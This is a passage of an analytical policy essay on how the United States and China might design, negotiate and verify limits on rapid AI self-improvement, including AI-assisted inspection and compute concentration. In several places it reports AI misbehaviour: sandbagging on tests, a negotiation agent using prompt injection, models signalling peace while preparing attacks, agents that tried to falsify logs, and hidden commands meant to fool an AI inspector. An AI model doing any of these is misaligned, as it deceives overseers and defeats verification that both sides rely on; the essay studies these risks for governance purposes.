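| Evidence | Test results every three months, plus research records that resident inspectors can read at any time |
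| Decision-maker | Three experts from each country report within 14 days. If either country's experts find that the trigger has been met, the duties begin 10 days later unless both presidents cancel them |
| First-day duties | Both governments order their developers to stop training runs above 10²⁵ operations and all AI research without human approval, and open every large data centre to inspectors. Customers keep using existing models |
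| Expiry | The duties end after 90 days unless both presidents renew them. The agreement ends after three years, with a review of the thresholds every six months |

The rule for cancelling a stop copies the Iran deal, so the stop goes ahead unless it is cancelled. MIRI's draft requires consensus between Washington and Beijing before their council can take a new step, so the leading country could prevent a stop by doing nothing.

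The first duties would begin 24 days after the evidence, whereas the test ban came more than nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. A 24-day delay would leave about five weeks of a two-month takeoff. But a takeoff that short could begin and end between two rounds of tests, so the agreement has a trigger that inspectors can report on the day they see it.

How quickly the limits could take effect depends on work that both countries would have to finish beforehand. Inspectors would need to live at the sites, and each government would need the legal power to order companies to stop. The countries would also have to negotiate the terms. If talks began in December 2026 and took nine months, like those on the Montreal Protocol, the two countries would sign in September 2027, the same year in which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher.

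### Can a developer dodge the trigger?

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. If later measurements had errors of the same proportional size and the true pace stayed at 1.9, a single reading would exceed 2.5 about 4 per cent of the time. With an alarm threshold of 2.5, the chance of at least one false alarm over two years of quarterly readings would be about 30 per cent. If the true pace rose to 3, a reading would still fall below the threshold about one time in eight.

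The parties could require two high readings in a row, which would cut the chance of a false alarm over the two years to about 1 per cent. But after a real rise to 3, the next two readings would fail to set off the trigger nearly one time in four, and even when they did set it off, it would go off three months later. These figures assume independent errors, but a badly chosen test would probably be wrong in the same direction every time.

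Developers could also cheat. They might keep their best model away from the tests, train it to do badly on them, or move the research to a company the agreement does not cover. The experts should therefore compare test results with chip records and employees' accounts. A country that was behind could declare a false alarm to hold up the leader. Its own developers would have to stop too, so a limit of one unsupported alarm a year might be enough to discourage this.

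With Liu's response levels, less would depend on any single reading, so a mistaken one would do less harm. At the lowest level, the two countries might only test more often. At the next, developers might have to wait before using a new model in research, and only the highest level would bring a full stop. Inspectors would already be watching closely when the decision to stop came. But the two countries would have several thresholds to argue about instead of one.

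### Would the side ahead keep its promise?

The leading country has the most to lose when the agreed limits are triggered. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem among companies, each of which does better by carrying on whatever the others do, even if all would prefer a general slowdown. A government that signs early has the advantage of not yet knowing whose models will go wrong or exactly who will be ahead.

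That uncertainty is limited, because both governments think they know who leads now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Washington might therefore expect to be the one that has to stop, and Beijing might expect the stop to keep it in second place. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, McGuire suggests that September's modest results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

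The 90-day limit means the leader gives up less by promising to stop. IFP puts the American lead at about eight months. That lead would stay the same if both countries stopped for three months, and would shrink to about five months if the United States stopped and China secretly carried on. This makes the promise attractive in ordinary times, but much less so if the leader believes a recursion could produce years of progress in those three months.

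A leader would have few innocent reasons to refuse a 90-day pause on terms it had helped to write, so its rival would learn more from a refusal than from months of spying. Under MAIM, the rival could then decide on sabotage sooner. A prepared agreement would thus strengthen deterrence even if the leader broke it. It could also make the crisis more dangerous, because the rival would know it might have only weeks to act.

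### Early rules and early mistakes

Governments that write rules early know less about what they are regulating. SALT I froze the number of launchers, and the number of warheads then grew. In the AI example, the six-monthly reviews could correct a bad threshold, and the three-year limit would end a bad agreement. The safest design would let the reviews change numbers and tests, but not who may trigger the limits or what happens once they are triggered, because the leading country could otherwise use each review to weaken duties it expected to face.

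Governments may also act differently as an agreement's end date approaches. The right to restore sanctions on Iran was due to lapse on 18 October 2025, and the three European countries used it seven weeks earlier. Near the end of a three-year AI agreement, a worried government might likewise declare the trigger met on weak evidence, while the leading country might delay its riskiest research until the agreement expired. The two governments could avoid some of this by negotiating the renewal a year early, when neither knew what the next tests would show.

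## Could AI speed up negotiation and inspection?

Preparing an agreement in advance saves time because people do much of the analysis and drafting before a crisis. AI might let them do the same work in days once talks have begun. AI might also read a rival's records without passing on the secrets in them, which human inspectors can't guarantee. There is little evidence for either idea, and much of it comes from games.

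### Which tasks could AI shorten?

The table divides a negotiation into six kinds of work. The judgements in it are rough because none of the experiments below measured time saved in real talks.

| Task | What AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling options | Compare many versions of a limit | Deciding which risks to accept |
| Drafting and translating | Write a text and compare its versions in two languages | Getting both delegations to accept each word |
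| Finding trades | Search for swaps that help both sides | Learning what each side really wants |
| Consulting ministries | Summarise positions and point out conflicts | Persuading ministries to give something up |
| Deciding | Very little | Waiting for leaders to choose |
| Checking compliance | Compare records with the agreed terms | Getting access to genuine records |

AI can already shorten the first two. It can find trades only if it is given each side's acceptable terms, which rival governments usually hide.

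In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) propose testing AI on similarly narrow jobs, such as listing policy options, flagging ambiguous clauses in a draft and tracking compliance, with an accountable official taking over between jobs. They say AI is already used in foreign-policy work, though researchers have hardly tested it there. Among 79,954 publications from 2018 to April 2026, they found five that directly evaluated AI at statecraft and seven that tested it through games such as Diplomacy. Governments may also have run secret tests.

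### What have the experiments shown?

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment, which tested the "Habermas Machine", a language model trained to mediate between people. Members of a group wrote down their opinions, and the model drafted a statement of what they had in common. They criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The 5,734 participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views often moved closer together.

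Tessler and colleagues studied small groups in Britain discussing subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. The participants had little reason to hide their opinions and lost nothing by accepting a statement. A government that told a mediator its real minimum terms would risk getting only those terms.

AI agents also bargained with each other in about 120,000 negotiations for *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with instructions written by 253 people. Each agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. The paper's later published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

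Agents told to be warm reached more deals but got less from each one. The best all-round agent worked through its goals, its limits and the other side's priorities before making offers, and reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations. The agent that won the most for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made its rivals reveal their bargaining positions.

The agents' deal over a chair required no inspectors and did not have to satisfy a senate or a defence ministry. The prompt injection result is more relevant to governments. If a ministry let its agent exchange messages directly with a rival's agent, its agent could reveal the ministry's minimum terms before any official noticed.

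Other researchers have made AI agents play countries. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents interact more stably when they send each other one short, non-binding sentence before each move. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) examines how agents use public messages to build informal rules. These results are mildly encouraging, but the agents in the first study measure success only in points. *TradeWar* (2026), a test of bargaining over trade, warns that its simplified setting is not meant for recommending real policies. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that language models and people can negotiate quite differently.

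Simulated nuclear crises are more relevant and less encouraging. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model announced an intention and chose an action, and the two could differ. The models sometimes signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. No model ever made a concession or withdrew, though they sometimes reduced the violence.

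Deadlines changed the results sharply. Claude won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to 75 per cent. An AI adviser that seemed sensible in tests without a deadline might therefore behave differently in talks that had to finish before a recursion. But every game ended with a winner, whereas governments negotiate arms control because both sides can gain.

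*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice that models give. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 25 of them about whether a country should cooperate with an arms-control agreement. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. On arms control, 10 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. On questions about escalating a crisis, all five answers from the same model agreed only 43 per cent of the time, so an official who asked once could not rely on the reply. The arms-control questions also only required a choice between "cooperate" and "do not cooperate", which is much simpler than working out terms.

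Newer, more capable models may give steadier advice, but that would not give rival governments a reason to tell each other the truth.

### Nineteen months instead of thirty

Even a very capable AI speeds up only part of a negotiation. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, talks that would have taken *T* months without it take *T* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) months.

Suppose, for illustration, that analysis and drafting took up 40 per cent of the thirty months of SALT talks, and that AI could have done that part ten times faster. That work would have taken just over one month instead of twelve, but the other eighteen months would have stayed the same, so the talks would still have taken about nineteen months. The table shows how the result depends on these guesses.

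| Share that AI speeds up | Talks if that share goes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 27 months | 24.6 months | 24 months |
| 40 per cent | 24 months | 19.2 months | 18 months |
| 60 per cent | 21 months | 13.8 months | 12 months |

If talks opened in December 2026 and took nineteen months, they would end in July 2028 instead of June 2029. That is a useful gain, but the talks would still end too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027.

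Forty per cent may be too generous, because the stalemate of 1970 and 1971 took up nine of the thirty months and better drafting would not have ended it. An AI system could have suggested the eventual compromise on the first day, but Nixon's and Brezhnev's governments would still have had to want it.

At Anthropic, employees' productivity rose twelvefold, but overall progress was only 1.7 times as fast. The formula also fits this gap if the twelvefold gain applied to about 45 per cent of the work.

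AI could even lengthen the talks. If each delegation could produce fifty drafts overnight, ministries would have more to read and object to. AI might save more time before the talks. Nixon's officials spent more than nine months preparing for SALT, in addition to the thirty months of talks. AI could have done some of their studies quickly, but not the bargaining between agencies.

### An inspector that answers yes or no

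AI could make a bigger difference to inspection, because a human inspector who reads a rival's code may remember it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could examine code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether the site was creating a destabilising new model. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. It would also require less labour than human visits, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes as possible today but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring.

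Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) explain how such a system might work in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely, and the company wants to keep its code secret. The two agree on a model, a question and the permitted answers. The model reads the code inside a sealed computer and can reply only "yes" or "no".

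Under the agreement Daley describes, the AI inspector might check whether a site had carried out an undeclared training run above the threshold. The developer would load its chip records, code and research logs into the sealed computer. The inspector would read them and give its answer to both governments, and the computer would then erase everything. The rival would learn whether the developer had kept the rule, but not how it trained its models.

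A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but thirty of them can pick out one possibility from about a billion (2³⁰) if each question is chosen in light of the previous answers. The two governments would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often the inspector could answer them.

### What would both sides have to trust?

Shumailov and colleagues set three requirements for the system. First, it must keep no memory of what it reads. Second, information must flow only along agreed paths, and both sides must be able to confirm that the right model is answering the right question. Third, the model must be honest and capable enough for the job.

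The first two depend on hardware. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip that the parties could X-ray and compare with its blueprints. It would sit in a cage that blocked radio signals, and its memory would be wiped after use. Secrets might still leak through its response time or power use. They also say that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips do not fully protect data in memory or guarantee that it is erased afterwards. An AI inspector therefore faces much the same obstacle as partial re-running, because both need a computer that both rivals trust.

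The model itself is harder to vouch for. Cryptography can sometimes prove that a calculation is correct and reveals nothing else, but trust in an AI inspector would rest on how it had behaved in tests. In one test, Shumailov and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, a thousand random networks and asked whether each was coloured correctly, with no two connected points the same colour. It was right only 35 per cent of the time. Newer models would very probably do better.

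The model succeeded more often when it wrote a program to do the check. This suggests a safer division of work, in which AI writes the program, experts from both countries read it, and an ordinary computer runs it on the records. The two countries would then have to trust the AI much less. This approach would suit checking how much compute a site had used, but it would not settle whether a set of messages showed AI doing research without human approval, because that requires judgement.

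Both sides would also have to trust the records, because even a perfect AI inspector would report that everything is in order if it read forged logs. AI inspection would add to the chip counts and recording devices described earlier, but could not replace them.

### Misleading the inspector

China and the United States would each have reason to suspect that the other's model contained hidden instructions, and examining the neural network's internals could not yet show whether it did. Publishing the model would let both countries study it, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that this would also make it easier to prepare inputs that fool it. A developer could hide commands in its own code telling the AI inspector to answer "no", much as the tournament agent hid commands in its messages.

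Each country could get around this by supplying the model that inspects the other. The inspecting country would trust its own model, and the inspected country would control the building and let the model send out only one word. The inspecting country would still need proof that nobody had replaced its model.

False alarms would be another problem. If AI inspectors checked 50 sites a week and wrongly reported a violation 1 per cent of the time, they would raise 26 false alarms a year. People would have to investigate each one, probably by reading the records that the system was supposed to keep secret.

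Better analysis could also help governments cheat. A developer with its own copy of the inspection AI could test disguises against it until one worked. The developer's agents might even deceive inspectors without being told to, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to falsify logs without instructions. AI could also find gaps in a draft agreement, and a government could keep quiet about them instead of asking to close them. The history of MIRVs suggests that governments sometimes prefer to keep such gaps. Daley also notes that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where neither side has one.

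These objections seem strongest against an AI inspector working alone. A developer that also faced network taps, whistleblowers and a rival's spies would have to evade all of them, and human inspectors could check a random sample of the AI's answers.

### Would the help arrive in time?

An AI system that can understand everything a leading laboratory is doing may be nearly able to do the research itself. If so, governments would get a good inspector only around the time they needed to stop a recursion.

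AI tools also save less time if they arrive after talks have begun. Suppose talks open in December 2026 and move at SALT's pace, but the tenfold speed-up in analysis and drafting becomes available only after a year. If analysis and drafting are spread evenly through the talks, the remaining eighteen months shrink to about eleven and a half. The talks then end in November 2028, four months later than if the tools had been available from the start.

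Even a small lead could be enough to answer this objection. AI could compare drafts, search logs or write monitoring software before it can run a laboratory, and people at the leading companies still choose most of the experiments. At ten times the usual speed, two months of AI analysis and drafting would equal twenty months of ordinary work, more than the twelve months in the SALT example.

Governments could create such a lead deliberately, for example through the 60-to-90-day waiting period Amodei has suggested. During that time, developers would not use a new model for AI research, but verification engineers could use it to write monitoring software and look for ways to defeat their own devices. Negotiators could use it to update the thresholds in prepared texts.

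This reply is persuasive for software and drafting, but much weaker for work that AI cannot easily speed up, such as making new chips, installing cameras in data centres or getting eight Chinese agencies to agree on a position. Both countries would also have to share the lead. If only the American delegation had the best model, Chinese negotiators would have good reason to fear loopholes they could not see, and to take longer over every clause.

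## Do short timelines make restraint easier by keeping developers and computing power concentrated?

A short timeline leaves governments less time to agree on limits, but fewer parties might have to agree. If dangerous AI comes soon, only a handful of American and Chinese companies will be able to build it. They will need chips from a narrow supply chain and data centres large enough for satellites to see, so the two governments might prevent it by restraining a few firms. If it comes later, better methods and more plentiful chips could let many other countries and companies build it, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover only some of them.

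### Altman's claim

Sam Altman made this argument briefly in a February 2023 OpenAI post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival of general AI and a slow takeoff. One reason was that "shorter timelines seem more amenable to coordination". The other was that an early arrival seemed more likely to lead to a slow takeoff, because there would be less of a compute overhang.

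A compute overhang is existing computing power that a new method could suddenly exploit. Suppose a developer discovers how to run an AI as good as a human researcher on 100 chips. With 10,000 chips, it could run 100 such researchers, and with a million it could run 10,000, without waiting for new factories. The more chips the world has when the discovery comes, the faster the takeoff could be.

OpenAI has since done much to increase demand for chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025. The essay *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* argues that Altman's plans for more chips contradict his own reasoning about overhang. Its author later pointed to up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals that OpenAI secured in 2025.

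Only about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training in 2025, and the rest served customers. If a discovery made research valuable enough, the company could nearly double its research compute by cutting customers off. This weakens a reply Altman could make, that chips already working on advanced AI are not an overhang. Developers can also rent more compute. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That contract covers about a quarter as much compute as Anthropic had in total at the end of 2025.

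Waiting may not make the overhang larger. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so renting everything else could at most have multiplied their share five to seven times. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, their share reaches about 80 per cent within five years, which would let them add only another quarter to the compute they were already using. There would be far more chips in total, but the leading companies would already be using most of them, and further growth would have to wait for factories to make more.

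An agreement could create an overhang of its own. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If governments stopped large training runs for three years but the stock kept tripling annually, developers would have about 27 times as much compute when the agreement ended or someone broke it. Scher and colleagues accept some of this risk in MIRI's draft agreement, which leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI. They note that a country without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, whereas one that had kept them could move quickly.

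### Who has the compute?

Nobody publishes a full account of who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates ownership from company filings, analysts' figures and press reports, and counts each chip by how many Nvidia H100s it could replace. The figures below are for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71 per cent | Estimate |
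| Share owned by Google alone | About 25 per cent | Estimate |
| Share owned by all Chinese companies | Just over 5 per cent | Estimate, without smuggled chips or computers rented abroad |
| Share used by the five leading American developers | Probably under half | Tentative estimate |
| Power capacity of OpenAI's data centres | 1.9 gigawatts | OpenAI's own figure |
| xAI's Colossus 1 and 2, in Memphis | About 550,000 H100-equivalents together | Estimate |
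| Amazon's Project Rainier, in Indiana | About 500,000 H100-equivalents | Estimate |

Much of this evidence supports the concentration argument. Ownership has become more concentrated since early 2024, when the five companies in the first row owned 63 per cent, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. A government enforcing a limit could therefore compare a developer's account of its chip use with that of the company that owns the chips. The largest sites are roughly fifty times the minimum size that satellites can reliably detect.

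Chip production is concentrated too, with fewer than twenty factories making the most advanced chips, but China is building its own supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, after the United States tightened export controls. Those controls help keep China's share of the world's compute small, but they also give China a reason to build a supply chain that Washington cannot cut off. The concentration that makes an early agreement attractive may therefore not last.

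The argument is weakest when it comes to compute that the leading developers do not use. Much of it runs advertising systems, smaller companies' models and work in fields such as biology. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also assigns a significant minority of chips to unnamed "other" customers. An agreement among the leading developers would leave these chips available to anyone who wanted to compete with them.

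### How far behind are the others?

Ownership of compute matters less if developers with little of it can nearly keep up. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the time these models take to match the best closed ones is roughly how long only a few companies have a capability.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the frontier since January, on an index combining many tests. They are further behind in hacking. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) quotes an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models through most of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind in October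 on a different set of tests.

The size of the measured gap depends a good deal on the choice of tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, while the tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which makes them harder to train for. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* also finds that public tests may understate the gap by almost half. Eight months therefore seems closer to the truth for DeepSeek, though CAISI, as a US agency, may not be impartial.

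A single model's results can give a misleading picture of America's AI lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the best American models in one ranking of front-end coding. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it still trailed them in cyber skills, which worry governments most. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so about 20 times.

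But Chinese developers have come close to the leading models with far less compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), yet Zhipu's GLM models were only months behind in hacking. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. Less than six months before, GPT-5 had scored 150 with about eleven times as many, though Epoch AI calls its estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ speculative. Kimi K2.5 would have fallen below the 10²⁵ operations at which Anthropic wants mandatory testing to begin.

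These figures weaken the claim that whoever controls most of the compute controls the danger. How much depends on how the followers keep up. Stopping the leaders would slow everyone if the followers largely copy them, for instance by training on the answers of American models. But if the followers could find the same methods themselves, stopping the leaders would only let them catch up. Scher and colleagues take the second view and estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but the pause wasn't enforced elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

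AISI also points out that nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model once its developer has published it. It treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders who have the best closed models can fix weaknesses before everyone gets similar tools. Parties to an agreement on open release would have the same few months to act after a closed model first shows a dangerous ability.

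### What would eight years do to a limit?

Suppose that in 2028 a dangerous AI takes 10²⁷ operations to train, about twice Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4. Training it in 100 days would take about 290,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of capacity. If the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold each year, as in the middle estimate for algorithmic progress, it falls about 6,500-fold (3⁸) in eight years.

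| Yearly fall in compute needed | H100s needed in 2028 | In 2032 | In 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 290,000 | 3,600 | 44 |
| 1.5 times | 290,000 | 57,000 | 11,000 |

At 2025 prices, 290,000 H100s cost about $9 billion and 44 cost about $1.4 million. Only a few companies and governments can spend $9 billion on chips, but thousands of organisations can spend $1.4 million. Those organisations would also need skilled people, data and knowledge of the methods, but inspectors could hardly search every building that might contain 44 chips.

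This calculation describes a capability that developers could already build in 2028, so it is much less relevant if governments reach 2036 without dangerous AI because it was hard to build. In that case, the first dangerous system would probably still need the largest data centres of 2036, and only a few companies could afford it. Cheap training runs that year would reproduce older, less capable systems. The number of developers near the frontier could even fall if OpenAI and Anthropic kept increasing their share of the world's compute.

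Governments might also reach 2036 because they had agreed in 2028 not to build what was already possible. That limit would then have to hold as the numbers in the table fell. The concentration argument is therefore a much stronger reason to sign an agreement early than to build dangerous AI early, although a developer in a hurry might prefer to read Altman's claim as a reason to build.

### Can governments keep the field narrow?

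If limits on research cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, as in the second row of the table, the forbidden training run would still need about 11,000 H100s in 2036, roughly the number at the smallest site that satellites reliably detect. Scher and colleagues want such limits because, without them, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They think the research probably depends on only thousands or tens of thousands of people, and that governments could interview these people and follow their work.

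A limit on research is much harder to check than a limit on large data centres, and one missed discovery could undo years of its effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed about 7.2-fold. That was roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. A similar discovery would reduce the 11,000 H100s in the table to about 1,500.

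Limits on chips could also help. But even if chip production slowed so much that the world's compute grew by only half each year, it would still increase about 26-fold in eight years, from 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to some 500 million. If inspectors lost track of just 1 per cent, the missing chips would equal a quarter of all the AI compute that existed in 2025. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They doubt that large secret state facilities exist today, but expect that governments might build some as they realize how superintelligence would affect their power.

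### What short timelines take away

Having few developers and concentrated computing power helps little if negotiators are not ready to take advantage of it. Even a basic verification system would take two and a half to three years to build, so work that began in December 2026 would finish in the second half of 2029, too late if dangerous AI arrives in 2028. Concentration reduces the work, since inspectors could live at a few dozen sites instead of waiting for sophisticated verification devices. But governments would have to open their most valuable laboratories to a rival, and they are more likely to do that after years of dealing with the rival's inspectors than on a first attempt.

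The technical methods would also be useful for only a limited time. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a dangerous capability first trained in 2028 would take about 1,200 H100s to train by 2033, and the training run would soon be too small for these methods. Partial re-running would be ready between December 2027 and December 2031 at best, so it might work well for only two to five years in enforcing a limit on that capability, unless limits on research slowed the fall in the compute needed.

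Short timelines also give governments less time to agree that the danger is real. The attack on Hugging Face and the arrival of Mythos have made Washington and Beijing more attentive, but Soviet and American leaders needed years to accept much simpler lessons. On a 2028 timeline, leaders would have to act mainly on forecasts.

Having few competitors may also make the leader less willing to stop. A company gains little by being first if it expects ten rivals to follow within weeks, but a country eight months ahead of its only serious rival could complete a two-month takeoff before the rival began one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the American lead may be growing because American companies use AI to develop their next models. If so, the United States has increasingly more to gain from refusing an agreement, and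 China has more reason to fear that it will refuse.

Finally, an early deadline leaves no time for a second attempt. The superpowers took nearly eleven years after the first MIRV test to sign a limit on MIRVs, and the delay was tolerable because deterrence held. Negotiators who chose the wrong compute threshold in 2027 might not discover the mistake until a dangerous system existed.

More time does not always make restraint easier. Spending on AI chips and data centres was on course to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3 per cent of American GDP, according to Epoch AI. By 2036 many more jobs, pensions and public services could depend on AI, and a limit that companies tolerate today might then look ruinous. People may also get used to small AI incidents.

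### 2028 or 2036?

The table compares an arrival in 2028 with the two ways of reaching 2036. The last column assumes efficiency keeps improving threefold a year.

| | Dangerous AI arrives in 2028 | It is hard to build and arrives in 2036 | Developers could build it in 2028, but limits hold until 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | About five American companies and a few Chinese ones | Perhaps still a few, with larger budgets | Possibly thousands of organisations |
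| Visibility | Sites with hundreds of thousands of chips | Even larger sites, but many more chips elsewhere | Training that fits in one room |
| Verification | Mostly people, with few tested devices | Tested devices, if research starts in time | Experienced inspectors looking for much smaller targets |
| Political will | Little so far, unless a crisis creates it | More evidence of danger, but a larger industry to restrain | An existing agreement that must survive changes of government |

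The second column looks better than the first on most counts. If dangerous AI is hard to build, the extra eight years improve verification and give leaders time to learn, while frontier development stays expensive. In that case, concentration is little reason to prefer short timelines. An exception would be if dangerous AI arrived in 2036 through an entirely different method that needed few chips from the start.

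The third column is harder to judge because its advantages and dangers grow together. Suppose a single violation is enough to defeat an agreement, and each party able to build the system has a 95 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that every party complies is about 90 per cent with two parties (0.95²) and 46 per cent with fifteen. Accepting those thirteen extra parties is worthwhile only if the added years roughly double the chance that governments have both working verification and the will to use it. With forty extra parties, that chance would have to rise nearly eightfold.

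Better preparation could quite possibly double the chance of restraint between 2028 and 2036, since so little verification exists today. It could raise the chance eightfold only if the chance in 2028 were below about one in eight, which it may be. With thousands of parties, no improvement in verification or political will would be enough. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, the spread of the technology probably starts to outweigh better preparation in the early 2030s. If limits on research hold the yearly gain to about 1.5-fold, the forbidden systems will still need sites that inspectors can find in 2036, and the extra time will help restraint more than the spread to additional developers hurts it.

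Altman's preferred combination also includes a slow takeoff, which concentration does not produce. With arrival in 2028 and a takeoff lasting several years, the two governments could take advantage of the small number of developers to build verification while the danger was becoming obvious. If takeoff lasted two months, they would know exactly which companies to stop but have almost no time to agree on stopping them.
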